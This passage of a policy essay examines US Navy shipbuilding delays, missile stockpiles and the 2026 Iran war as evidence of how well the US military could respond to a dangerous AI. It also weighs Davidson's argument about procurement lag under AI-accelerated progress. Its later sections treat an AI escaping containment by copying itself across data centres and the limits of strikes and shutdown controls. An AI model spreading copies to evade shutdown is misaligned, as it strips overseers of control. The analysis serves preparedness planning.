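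The goal is to launch the first FF(X) in 2028, after which the shipyard will still have to finish the ship. In late October 2026, the chief executive of HII, which owns Ingalls, said work was on schedule but the company needed a contract by the end of December to meet the 2028 goal, according to Defense Daily's *HII Says Frigate On Schedule To Be In Water By 2028*.

The plan is much less risky than the Constellation was, since Ingalls already knows how to build the parent ship. However, the Navy wants 79 of these frigates and will need at least one more shipyard, which would have to learn how to build them. Building a familiar ship can also go wrong. The Coast Guard and Ingalls abandoned the eleventh cutter in 2025 after the Coast Guard found corrosion throughout its steel plates, which the yard had not protected properly before construction. Oakley thinks using an existing design can work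 if the Navy also makes decisions promptly and doesn't return to its old habits with the next ship.

### A fleet that isn't growing

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of federal programs for Congress, analysed the Navy's latest 30-year plan in November 2026. On 1 November, the Navy had 286 battle force ships (those it counts toward its official fleet size). It plans to have 398 by 2056.

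CBO expects the plan to cost $53.8 billion a year, 18% more than the Navy's estimate of $45.7 billion, according to PortNews' *US Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan to cost $54bn a year*. CBO's figure is also 41% more than Congress has provided on average over the past five years. CBO bases its estimates on what earlier ships cost, and they are almost always higher than the Navy's, according to The Maritime Executive's *CBO* (2026). Its figure may still be too low, because it assumes that the shipyards will overcome their delays within 15 years.

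In the 2000s, shipyards took five or six years to build a destroyer or a submarine, but under current schedules they need ten or eleven. Only seven months earlier, *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (Labs, 2026) gave CBO's figure as nine to ten years. CBO starts counting when Congress funds the ship, so some of those years pass before construction begins.

Aircraft carriers also take longer to build than they used to. Each of the older Nimitz-class carriers took seven or eight years, while the current Ford-class carriers are taking ten or eleven. A Navy review in 2024 found that the Ford-class *Enterprise* was running 18 to 26 months late. Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, which builds all the carriers, is now behind schedule on three.

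Labs calculates that the Navy would have more than 300 ships today if the yards still worked as fast as they used to. Slow construction leaves it about 20 ships short on average between 2026 and 2030, most of them destroyers and submarines. That is a serious loss, but it explains only part of the gap between the present fleet and the Navy's goal of 381 ships. The Navy's plans also often needed more money than it received.

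Repairs are late too. A third of the Navy's 48 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it in April 2026, against a target of no more than a fifth, and destroyers spend twice as long in maintenance as the Navy projected in 2012. The war with Iran has since added to the strain. Meeting the submarine target and the destroyer projection would make about six more submarines and 12 more destroyers available, nearly as many ships as the Navy lacks because of slow construction. Faster repairs would help far more than new ships in a crisis that begins next year.

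### The battleships

The most expensive new item in the plan is a class of 15 nuclear-powered battleships named after President Trump. CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026) estimates their total cost at about $275 billion. The first ship would cost about $23 billion and the average slightly more than $18 billion, so each would cost roughly as much as an aircraft carrier.

The Navy had estimated $15.1 billion for the first ship, but that was before it chose nuclear power. The reactor doesn't explain most of the difference, since CBO thinks 15 battleships with conventional engines would still cost $243 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *CBO Estimates $275B Cost for Golden Fleet*. Because the design isn't finished, CBO multiplied the ship's expected weight by the average cost per ton of three earlier types of warship. It then added 16% because shipbuilding costs rise faster than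 other prices, and 12% for the shipyards' current troubles. CBO calls the result highly uncertain.

The switch to nuclear power also changed who could build the ship. In April 2026 the two yards that build destroyers, Bath Iron Works in Maine and Ingalls, both indicated that they could handle a 35,000-ton battleship. In May the Navy revealed that the ship would be nuclear-powered, which neither yard is certified to build. Newport News is the only yard certified to build nuclear-powered surface ships, and it is already running late on three carriers.

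The Navy wants to order the first battleship in 2028, although the design is still at an early stage. CBO warned that starting construction too soon could cause more delays and raise costs, and cited the Constellation as a reason for doubt, according to gCaptain's *CBO*. In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed removing the $1 billion the Navy wanted for early purchases, according to Outlook India's *Trump-Class Battleships*. The Navy doesn't expect the first ship to enter service until 2036.

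### Why the ships are late

Unfinished designs and shifting requirements caused most of the Constellation's problems. Commercial shipbuilders avoid both by settling the design before construction, and usually deliver large, complex ships within about four years of signing a contract, according to Oakley. Navy programs commonly take more than ten years. The Navy probably couldn't match four years, because warships need missiles and combat radars that tankers and cruise ships don't, but it could still finish its designs before it starts building.

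These mistakes can't explain why destroyers are late. The Arleigh Burke class is largely a design from the late 1970s and early 1980s, which the Navy has upgraded many times. The yards have built dozens of them and used to build them in half the time. According to CBO, destroyers that Congress has already funded are on average five years behind schedule. GAO looked at the newest version under construction in February 2026 and found delays of 22 to 58 months, up from 8 to 33 months a year earlier.

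Labs thinks labour is probably the biggest cause in recent years. Experienced shipyard workers have been retiring, and their replacements often leave because they can earn similar wages in easier jobs. Meanwhile the yards have more to do, since the tonnage of naval ships under construction grew by 80% between 2014 and 2024. Higher pay seems to be helping. Bath Iron Works and Electric Boat, a submarine builder in Connecticut, now lose fewer than 10% of their workers a year through resignations. But some of the improvement may come from drawing workers away from other yards. One Coast Guard shipbuilder told GAO that it had lost several workers in two weeks to a nearby yard whose pay rises the Navy had helped to fund.

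Parts are another bottleneck. About 70% of the companies that supply critical submarine components have no competitor, so trouble at a single firm can delay a submarine. The Navy also has few shipyards to choose from. Eight build most of the ships for the Navy and the Coast Guard, and two have built every large surface warship for the past 40 years. When one of these yards falls behind, the Navy usually can't move the work to another yard.

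Unstable orders make companies less willing to invest in workers and equipment. In the mid-2000s the Navy stopped buying Arleigh Burke destroyers to build Zumwalts, and the yards bought tools and trained people for the new ship. Then the Navy went back to Arleigh Burkes, and the yards had to restart their old production lines. The Navy ordered only four destroyers between 2006 and 2010, after generally ordering three a year. Something similar could happen if a future president cancels the battleships. Congress adds to the uncertainty, because it may not fund what the administration requests. For 2027 the administration asked for $60.2 billion for shipbuilding, and the Senate committee proposed $41.6 billion.

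In recent years the Navy has generally had the money for the ships it ordered, but the yards couldn't deliver them on time. Since 2018 the Pentagon has put more than $10 billion into the companies that build submarines and their parts. The goal is to build two Virginia-class attack submarines a year, but as of June 2025 the yards were building about one a year.

The Pentagon also has trouble showing what the money achieved. When GAO examined the files of the 15 largest of these investments, only three contained any of the monthly updates that officials said they used to monitor progress. One investment of $254 million had no record of monitoring. The Navy says it will need much more money but can't say how much. New welders take years to become skilled, so some of the benefit may be still to come.

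Mobilisation may not solve all of the Navy's shipbuilding problems. American yards built ships very quickly in the Second World War, but the recent submarine spending suggests that money alone doesn't produce skilled workers or new suppliers quickly. The Pentagon spent that money under peacetime rules, however, so the results are poor evidence about what the country could do if it made shipbuilding an overriding priority.

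### Ninety recommendations

GAO had been warning the Navy about most of these problems for years. In the decade to March 2025 it made 90 recommendations on shipbuilding, and the Navy agreed with many of them. Oakley reported that the Navy had fully addressed 23 and partly addressed seven, together a third of the total. Another 52 were still open, and GAO had closed the other eight without any action from the Navy because circumstances had changed.

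This measure is crude because some recommendations are recent, some matter much more than others, and GAO is grading the response to its own advice. The record on design is a better reason for concern, since design problems ruined the Constellation. Oakley testified in April 2026 that the Navy and the Coast Guard had left 70% of GAO's design recommendations unimplemented over the past decade. The Navy did accept GAO's advice to measure the frigate's design progress properly, but only after starting construction.

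### Whether shipbuilding predicts the response to an AI

Hardly any response to a dangerous AI would need a new ship. To strike a data centre overseas, for example, officials would use existing ships and aircraft. A small fleet could matter indirectly, such as if another country attacked while American leaders were distracted, but sceptics make the much stronger claim that the military would fail to stop the AI.

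The Navy's shipbuilding problems help predict how the military would respond to a dangerous AI only if they reflect a weakness that would also show up elsewhere. Some causes of these problems are much stronger evidence of such a weakness than others.

| Cause of late ships | Is it peculiar to ships? | Relevance to a dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished designs | No; the Army's headset program also bought equipment before it worked | High for precautions bought in advance, such as built-in shutdown controls |
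| Shifting requirements | No | High for the same precautions, since the threat will keep changing |
| Labour | The shortage of shipyard workers is; trouble competing for scarce skills isn't | Moderate, because most AI specialists work for private companies |
| Single suppliers | The submarine parts are; dependence on a few firms isn't | Moderate, because a few companies control the leading AI models |
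| Few yards | Yes, mostly | Very low |
| Unstable budgets | No, but they do most harm to projects lasting many years | Low in a sudden crisis, higher for preparations |

The false 88% figure is more worrying for an AI response than any of the delays, because nobody corrected it until the Navy had committed billions of dollars. A program to install emergency shutdown controls could make the same mistake by counting the sites that have received equipment without checking that it works. The remedy is to test the controls regularly under realistic conditions, which is far easier than testing a half-built frigate.

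Construction has slowed much more for some Navy ships than for others. Supply ships used to take about four years to build and now take about five, while the time for destroyers has roughly doubled. The Navy buys both under broadly the same rules, so if bureaucracy were the main problem, supply ships should have slowed about as much. The complexity of warships and the strain on the few yards that build them probably explain most of the difference. Network tools and secure radios have little in common with a destroyer, so these delays may not apply to them.

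The Navy is also trying a quicker approach with drone ships. It has ordered 30 medium-sized unmanned vessels, ten from each of three suppliers, at an average of about $40 million each, according to PortNews' *US shipbuilder HII wins Navy order for 10 ROMULUS unmanned vessels*. When HII, which also owns Newport News and Ingalls, won its order, it already had five such vessels under construction at smaller yards in Louisiana. Its team had also completed a 13-day evaluation that included 28 hours of sailing without human control. The first deliveries are due by the end of September 2027. On-time delivery would suggest that the Navy can buy some vessels quickly, but the Constellation was also on schedule before it fell behind.

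## What the 2026 war with Iran showed about US forces

The war with Iran, now in its tenth month, is the best recent evidence of how well US forces fight with the weapons they already have. Those forces would have to act first in a sudden AI emergency. Late ships and over-budget missiles mainly show how badly the Pentagon buys weapons.

Both sides of the dispute can cite the war as evidence. Sceptics can point out that the world's strongest navy has failed to restore normal traffic through one narrow waterway, and their opponents can answer that American forces have won nearly every engagement. Both claims are true. Winning engagements, sustaining a long campaign and achieving a war's aims require different strengths.

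### Nine months of war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba later succeeded him. American officials gave various reasons for the war, some of which changed as it went on. *The Price of Doubt* (Jackson, 2026) lists four military aims: to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and the factories that make them, destroy its navy, cut it off from its allied militias and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. The Strait of Hormuz was still open, so reopening it was not one of the aims. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait, which lies between Iran and Oman and is 21 nautical miles across at its narrowest.

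Iran responded to the strikes by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Sources disagree about the date, but Jackson's, 4 March, is probably the best of the three. Viscovich, in *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms*, gives 10 March, when Iran announced that it had mined the shipping channels. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Remains Heavily Restricted Amid US-Iran Clashes* dates the disruption from 28 February, the day the war began. The date is debatable because Iran closed the strait with threats and attacks on ships, so traffic dwindled over several days. Talmadge (2026), in *The Hormuz minefield*, wrote on 13 March that tanker traffic had plummeted "over the past week", which suggests that shipowners were staying away before the mining announcement.

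A ceasefire on 8 April ended the first 39 days of fighting. Talks then failed, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In mid-June the two governments reached an interim agreement that lifted the blockade and partly reopened the strait, but it collapsed in early July after new attacks on merchant ships. The United States resumed its strikes and restored the blockade on 14 July, according to Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026). Strikes later became less frequent, though Iran kept attacking ships.

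As of early December, neither Iran nor the United States has given way. Iran's top security official said on 4 December that the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. President Trump says he no longer needs a deal because the blockade is working. Qatar, one of the mediators, admits that its efforts sometimes reach a stalemate, according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026).

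### How well the forces fought

According to Reisener's *Bare Shelves* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets before the April ceasefire, or over 300 a day, and intercepted more than 1,700 missiles and drones. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the number of targets at more than 12,000, according to Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*.

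The defence was very good too. Jackson credits American warships with a near-perfect record against cruise missiles, drones and swarms of small boats. The record on land was a little worse. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published the most detailed public estimates of the war's effect on American weapons. Its paper *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, by Park, found that some attacks got past the defences and caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but didn't reduce what the forces could do. Some of the damage was to the missile defences. Small Wars Journal mentions "broken and destroyed batteries" of one system, and says the United States has only ever received 13 of the radars that this system depends on.

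Two naval captains, Al Collins and Kevin Eyer, give the most favourable verdict. In The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Outperforms in Mideast, But a Pacific War Would Test Endurance*, they argue that the force performed at a very high level "by nearly any operational measure". Jackson agrees with them about how the Navy fought. Collins and Eyer also warn that fighting Iran or Yemen's Houthi movement tests a navy under narrow conditions, and that success against them doesn't prove it could keep fighting China for months or years.

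Caution also partly explains the Navy's record. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* reports that no warship able to fire the Navy's main long-range interceptors operated inside the Persian Gulf before the April ceasefire. The ships stayed in the Arabian Sea and the eastern Mediterranean, while most of Iran's fire went towards the Gulf states. That was sensible, but it leaves some doubt about how well they would perform close to the Iranian coast. In May, fast boats reportedly attacked destroyers crossing the strait, and the destroyers sank several of them. Viscovich, a retired naval commander, thinks the Navy would be reluctant to send destroyers worth $2.5 billion each through the strait regularly, because they would have little room to manoeuvre.

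Counting targets can also mislead, because the total leaves out what the attackers missed. Iran still has thousands of missiles and drones, according to the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, cited by Fox News. Three months into the war, Jackson described the Revolutionary Guard's irregular forces as largely intact. They had spread mobile anti-ship missiles, drones and fast boats along the coast, and these were the weapons that threatened merchant ships.

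### How long the missiles lasted

The United States relies mainly on two land-based interceptors to stop ballistic missiles, the Patriot and the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD). THAAD destroys them at greater heights, while the Patriot also works against aircraft and cruise missiles. Both were scarce before the war. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned in December 2025 that supplies would stay low until 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

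A war can use up a missile stock quickly, as happened with the Patriot. CSIS estimates that the United States had 2,330 of the modern version before the war and fired between 1,060 and 1,430 in the first 39 days. At that rate, 27 to 37 a day, the whole stock would have lasted nine to twelve weeks. The factory was making about 650 a year, and about half went to other countries, leaving roughly 325 for American forces. They were therefore firing Patriots 30 to 40 times as fast as they were getting new ones. At 325 a year, replacing what they fired would take between 3.3 and 4.4 years.

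Actual deliveries have been even slower, with American forces receiving only 172 Patriots in fiscal year 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*. CSIS still expects the stock to recover by mid-2029, because the Army has asked for 3,203 more and the first should arrive that May. But this forecast covers only the 39-day campaign. After the fighting in July, 759 to 827 Patriots remained, about a third of the pre-war stock, according to CSIS estimates in Stars and Stripes (2026).

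The recovery time depends heavily on how many of each missile the Pentagon was buying before the war. The table uses Park's figures for the Patriot and two long-range cruise missiles, the ship- and submarine-launched Tomahawk and the air-launched JASSM.

| Missile | Fired in the first 39 days | Average bought per year before the war | When the stock should recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 1,060–1,430 | 225 | Mid-2029 |
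| Tomahawk | More than 1,000 | 86 | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | More than 1,100 | Nearly 500 | Within about a year |

American forces fired similar numbers of Tomahawks and JASSMs, but they will wait several years longer for replacement Tomahawks. In 39 days they fired as many Tomahawks as the Pentagon had bought in almost 12 years. The Pentagon has now asked for 785 more in a single year, but these won't start arriving until March 2030. The Air Force had been buying JASSMs steadily for years, so large deliveries were already on the way when the war began.

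Stocks are classified, and the estimates sometimes conflict. CSIS estimated that between 234 and 278 THAAD interceptors were left in late July, out of 452 before the war. Winkie and Cohen reported that sources had told CNN this was close to the government's own figures. About a week later, CNN reported from other sources that US forces had used nearly 80% of the stock, which would leave only about 90 (Aris, 2026, *US has burned through half Patriot, 80% of THAAD interceptors fighting Iran*). A week of fighting is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but either figure would mean a serious shortage.

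People also disagree about whether the shortages limited the war itself. CSIS says that the United States has enough munitions for any plausible course of the war with Iran, and that the main danger is a later war with China. One reason is that the forces have plenty of cheaper bombs, though aircraft must fly over enemy territory to drop them. But in July an American official told *The Washington Post* that there were too few munitions "to safely sustain operations", according to JINSA's *Arsenal of Procrastination*. Both views could be right. The forces could keep bombing Iran for a long time, but with fewer interceptors they would have to let more incoming missiles through or risk firing fewer shots at each.

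Missile stocks are low for reasons that go back decades. According to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, planners after the Cold War expected short regional wars that would need fewer missiles. The Pentagon also encouraged defence companies to merge, and the number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five. The remaining companies kept little spare capacity. When the services had to make cuts, they often cut missiles, which are stored out of sight in bunkers, and kept aircraft and ships. US forces also used up stock in other recent operations, firing at least 135 Tomahawks at the Houthis under President Biden and several dozen JASSMs in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela.

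Since the war began, the government has ordered far more missiles. In June and July, Lockheed Martin won seven-year contracts worth $35.3 billion for THAAD and $58.6 billion for the Patriot, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. The plan is to raise production capacity for Patriots from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. In November, though, the Pentagon was still receiving only about 20 a month. Rocket motors are the biggest bottleneck. CSIS says the immediate problem is time rather than money, since missiles arrive two to four years after the Pentagon signs a contract.

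Rebuilding missile stocks also requires deciding which missiles matter most. GAO reported in November that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production and funding to what its forces need, and no office in charge of rebuilding the stocks, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026). Officials told GAO that the services often buy munitions in reaction to events. Fakti.bg's *Pentagon seeks another $45 billion for munitions* reports that the Pentagon is asking Congress for that additional sum.

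The war has also strained ships and crews. Oliverio (2026) argues in *The US Navy has battled operational tempo ordeals for years* that the Navy has long worked its ships very hard with few aircraft carriers available, and that vague planning is one reason the problem has got worse. Threats from the Houthis forced one carrier and its escorts to sail around Africa instead of through the Red Sea. Spare parts also ran short in places. According to Small Wars Journal, the Army probably took parts from a THAAD battery in South Korea to repair batteries in the Middle East, which would have weakened South Korea's defence. Because shipyards and repairs are already running late, the Navy can't easily replace or rest the ships it is wearing out.

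### Why ships stayed away

In 2025, an average of about 138 ships a day passed through the strait. By late May 2026, ordinary commercial traffic had fallen to less than a tenth of its former level. Jackson, a Marine lieutenant colonel who works as a planner at US Cyber Command, tries to explain in an essay why the navy couldn't restore that traffic even though it kept winning.

Jackson argues that shipowners and insurers decide whether a strait is open. An owner will send a ship through only if that costs less than the alternatives. Much of the cost is the war-risk premium, the surcharge that insurers add for sailing through a war zone, which depends on how long they expect the danger to last. Even if the Navy stops 99 missiles out of 100, insurers still have to worry that the other one will sink a tanker. The Payne Institute's *End of the Uncontested Sea* reports that early in the war, premiums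 for one tanker's passage rose to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some insurers refused to quote. Jackson thinks continued bombing makes things worse because it reminds insurers every day that the strait is a war zone.

He draws on two earlier campaigns. From January 2024, American and allied warships shot down most of what the Houthis fired at ships in the Red Sea, but container traffic through the Suez Canal still fell by about 75% and stayed low even when the attacks paused. In 1987, the United States registered 11 Kuwaiti tankers that Iran was threatening as American ships. This shifted much of the risk to the government, and trade recovered. Jackson wants the US government to insure ships itself, run convoys on a published schedule, make successful attacks rare enough for insurers to tolerate, and say how the war will end.

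Later shipping traffic supports part of this, since a shaky political deal brought back more ships within days than months of military success had. In the three weeks after the June agreement, an average of 34 ships carrying oil, gas and other commodities crossed the strait each day, with a peak of 59 (Avcioglu, 2026, *Hormuz traffic nearly halts as renewed US-Iran strikes rattle energy shipping*). The number fell to 14 on 8 July as the agreement collapsed.

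However, Jackson makes the problem sound more economic than it is. Insurers had good reason to be afraid. Between 1 and 26 November, attackers hit 17 tankers in the strait, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), and a sailor who went missing after one attack was later found dead. If the United States had destroyed the mobile launchers, insurers would eventually have noticed that the attacks had stopped. The bombing failed to reopen the strait partly because it missed those launchers, so the failure was military as well as economic. Jackson's main remedy may also be harder to carry out than it was in 1987, when Iran relied on mines and small boats and had no modern drones.

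The strait isn't completely closed either. Between 22 and 25 November, American forces helped 128 ships across. That is 32 a day, a little under a quarter of the traffic in 2025, though some other ships cross without American help. Crossings by ships with their tracking transponders on fell to 6% of the prewar level, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). But that figure misses a lot of traffic, because Gulf producers have been exporting oil on tankers with their transponders off, according to Tan's *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (2026). Rory Johnston, an oil analyst cited by EconoTimes, estimates that 10 to 12 million barrels a day are getting through, compared with about 20 million in 2025. So perhaps half the oil is still moving, at considerable risk to the crews. The White House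 exaggerates when it calls the shipping lanes safe and open.

The White House has a stronger case on the blockade. By early December the Navy had turned back 163 ships. Central Command said in November that it had stopped more than $30 billion of Iranian crude oil exports. Prices in Iran were 89% higher in October than a year earlier, though the war and other sanctions probably contributed. So far none of this has made Iran concede, and oil still costs over 30% more than before the war.

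Progress on the original four aims is mixed at best. American strikes have destroyed a great deal, but Iran can still fire missiles and send out small boats. Its allies are still fighting, and in October the Houthis launched waves of drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia. The nuclear aim is harder to judge, because Iran proposes to leave its nuclear program to later negotiations. By November, the Pentagon estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war.

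### What might carry over to an AI emergency

The clearest good news is that existing forces can act fast. President Trump gave the order to attack at 20:38 UTC on 27 February, and Central Command announced the first strikes at 06:35 the next morning, ten hours later. Slow procurement didn't delay the attack because the aircraft, missiles and crews were already in place. If officials knew which data centre was running a dangerous AI, the military could probably reach it within hours or days almost anywhere in the world.

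But the attack on Iran followed weeks of preparation. In January and February the United States had carried out its largest military build-up in the region since 2003, and it chose when to attack. In an AI emergency, officials might not have weeks to prepare or a list of targets. The speed of the first strikes is therefore good evidence of how quickly US forces could act in an emergency that officials have planned for, but weaker evidence of how quickly they could act in one that takes officials by surprise.

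The missile shortage matters less directly, since the military would have little use for Patriots against an AI. But any long response will use up something that is slow to replace. Network specialists can't work round the clock for months, for example, and a country that shuts down infected equipment needs spares. As with Tomahawks and JASSMs, most of the specialists and spares available in the first year would be ones trained or bought earlier.

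Shutdown controls would already struggle to win funding in peacetime, and they share the missiles' disadvantage of sitting unused for years. George's warning about interceptors is discouraging because it shows that senior officials can be well aware of a shortage and still be years from fixing it.

Iran's scattered launchers are the closest parallel to an AI that has spread. Accurate strikes didn't stop the attacks on shipping, because enough launchers survived to keep threatening ships. Similarly, if an AI had copies in many data centres, the military could carry out a strike on one of them perfectly while the other copies kept running. Copying software is also much quicker than building a launcher.

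Jackson's point about confidence may also apply to an AI attack. If authorities disconnected part of the internet to contain an AI, hospitals and banks would want proof that it was gone before they reconnected. Like shipowners, they would be asking for proof that a threat is absent, which is hard to give. Months of disruption could therefore follow even a successful response.

A dangerous AI would differ from Iran in other ways. Iran has a coast, so the Navy knows roughly where attacks on the strait will come from, while copies of an AI could be in any country. But those copies would need computers and electricity that belong to somebody, and most owners would presumably want to help, whereas Iranian commanders do all they can to hide their launchers. If the AI were still confined to its developer's machines, dispersal wouldn't be a problem.

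Iran also has a government, which can suffer from a blockade, make threats and sign agreements. A deal produced the biggest recovery in visible shipping traffic. If the adversary were an AI, officials might have nobody to make a deal with, but they also wouldn't need insurers' consent. The Navy can't order a frightened shipowner to sail, whereas a government with the right legal powers could order a cloud company to switch off its machines, and the order would work even if investors objected.

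Finally, the United States has fought Iran with limits that it might not accept in an AI emergency. Viscovich argues that troops would have to seize and hold part of the Iranian coast to push the launchers back from the strait, an operation that could kill many people. The United States has not tried this. The state of the strait therefore partly reflects the losses American leaders were willing to accept to reopen it, and they would probably accept far greater losses to stop an AI that threatened the country's survival. The war is thus weaker evidence for the sceptics than it first appears, although greater willingness to fight would be of little use against copies of an AI that nobody could find.

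## What procurement delay means when AI advances quickly

American forces fought Iran with destroyers whose basic design dates from around 1980 and still won nearly every engagement. Old designs can stay useful for decades when technology changes slowly. If AI made research much faster, designs might lose their value within a few years, and each year of procurement delay would do far more harm than it does today.

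### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI might advance, sets out this worry in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. He starts from the common prediction of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and technology advances faster and faster. People from Washington have told him that the government and the military will be very slow to adopt new technology. If both things are true, a simple multiplication gives how far behind the military falls:

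*effective technological lag = delay × speed-up*

The delay is the time between choosing a technology and having it in service. The speed-up is how many times faster technology is advancing than before. Multiplying a three-year delay by a speed-up of 30 gives a lag of 90 years of progress at the old pace, which Davidson rounds up to 100.

| Delay | Lag at the old pace (×1) | Lag at ×5 | Lag at ×30 |
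|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 5 years | 30 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 15 years | 90 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 25 years | 150 years |
| 12 years | 12 years | 60 years | 360 years |

Davidson suggests that a rival with technology 30 to 100 years more advanced could win with 1% of the American military budget, or $10 billion. On this argument, no legitimate organisation would take the opportunity, because only the military has the authority to buy weapons and it is too bureaucratic to do so in time. A private company or a group inside the government might take it illegitimately.

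Davidson offers three remedies. The military could greatly speed up procurement, probably by automating it. Governments could hold back rapid technological progress until procurement is both fast and safe. Or they could watch more closely for anyone secretly building weapons. He admits that the first remedy will seem backwards to many people who worry about AI safety, since their instinct is to delay the military's use of AI.

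Davidson uses the speed-up of 30 as an illustration and doesn't try to show that it will happen. A milder version of the problem already exists. Ryan, in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that better technology sometimes appears before the military has finished buying the previous generation. An opinion article in TechInformed says China could complete four to six development cycles of 18 to 24 months each while the Pentagon delivers one weapon, though twelve years would leave room for six to eight. The comparison is unfair to the Pentagon, because it sets the time needed to field a major weapon against the time needed to update a drone or software.

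The 12-year row of the table, which uses GAO's average for major programs, is the least realistic at high speeds. Officials would cancel a weapon and buy something else rather than keep building it through the equivalent of 360 years of progress.

The formula also assumes that technology has advanced at the faster rate throughout the delay. If progress sped up to 30 times the ordinary rate only a year ago, a weapon that the Pentagon chose three years ago would be 32 years behind (two years of progress from the first two years and 30 from the last), not 90. The lag would build up over a few years, giving officials some time to notice it and change their procurement methods.

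### From research to weapons

Davidson's formula treats progress in research and progress in usable weapons as the same thing. This is nearly true for software. If a laboratory trains a better AI model for spotting intruders in a network, a customer might be running it within days. But a better drone still has to be built in a factory, with parts such as motors and batteries.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program is a good test of procurement speed, because it buys about the simplest weapons that fly. The $1.1 billion program aims to give every squad cheap attack drones, which a soldier steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon orders from the best. The first trial ended in March 2026. By early June the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones from ten companies, against a forecast of 30,000, according to Tech Times'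 *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). One company, Neros, had shipped its whole order of 2,400. The other nine had shipped about 560 between them, bringing the total to roughly 15% of the drones ordered. The main obstacle was a shortage of components, according to Roblin's August report, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026).

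These companies had money, a willing buyer and finished designs, but most still couldn't deliver quickly. Better AI might help them design drones faster without giving them more parts. But three months from a competition to the first deliveries is very fast for the Pentagon, and by September it planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second trial, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

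A rival would need parts and factories too, so the military's own lag matters less than the difference between the two sides:

*technological gap = (military's delay − rival's delay) × speed-up*

If the military needs three years to field a technology and a rival needs one, a 30-fold speed-up turns the two-year delay into a gap of 60 years of progress at the normal pace. If manufacturing and testing take everyone two years and the Pentagon's procedures add one more, the gap is 30 years. Physical limits that slow everyone therefore reduce the problem Davidson describes but don't remove it. A rival could skip much of the testing, but it would then risk discovering faults in its first battle, as the Army nearly did with its headsets.

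The physical limits might also weaken. Davidson mentions an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots would speed up production as well as research. That would bring back the very large gaps in the table, but it would probably come later than the speed-up in research, because the robots have to be built first.

### What old weapons are still worth

The American military of 1996 was 30 years behind that of 2026, but it already had stealth aircraft, Tomahawk missiles and nuclear submarines. A rival with $10 billion could buy about four modern destroyers at $2.5 billion each, and they would surely lose to the whole US Navy of 1996. A clever rival would buy drones instead and could do terrible damage in a surprise attack, but it is hard to see how drones would defeat submarines in the middle of an ocean. So a 30-year lag looks survivable, but a 90-year lag looks much worse because the American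 military of 1936 had no jets or nuclear weapons.

Davidson doesn't explain why a lead of 30 to 100 years should make up for a budget a hundred times smaller. Each of the rival's dollars would have to buy 100 times as much fighting power. A 90-year lead would achieve this if military value for money had historically improved by about 5% a year, but a 30-year lead would require about 17% a year. Value for money in computers has improved faster than 17% a year for long periods, though for warships it probably hasn't exceeded even 5%. American forces also own equipment from decades of spending, so a rival with $10 billion would face far more than one year's budget could buy.

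New technology also makes some old weapons useless and leaves others as dangerous as ever. Christopher Kirchhoff said in his Conversations with Tyler interview that Russian drones had destroyed a quarter of the Ukrainian tanks in one case, and he thought land warfare with crewed armoured vehicles was probably ending. But the Air Force's nuclear missiles, which use a 1960s design, can still destroy a city.

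New weapons can also lose their value quickly. Tyler Cowen pointed out to Kirchhoff that Turkish drones already seemed less powerful than a few years earlier. According to Tech Times, the winner of the first Gauntlet, a drone from the London company Skycutter, receives its commands through up to 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it. Jammers block radio signals, so they don't affect it. An army with expensive new jammers could therefore lose its advantage to drones that use fibre-optic cable, and nobody could have predicted this by counting technological years, because the cable is decades old.

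History also gives some support to scepticism about technology. *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) recounts that General William Westmoreland thought electronic sensors would transform warfare in Vietnam, but the Vietcong found fairly simple ways around them. In the 1991 Gulf War, defence officials and contractors claimed that a single laser-guided bomb could destroy a target. GAO later calculated that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones. Abou-Elias and Hartung are long-standing critics of Pentagon spending, and they pick cases in which technology disappointed. The technological leads in those cases were also much smaller than 90 years. Still, the cases are a good reason to doubt that the chance of victory rises at a fixed rate with the size of a technological lead.

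### Building in secret

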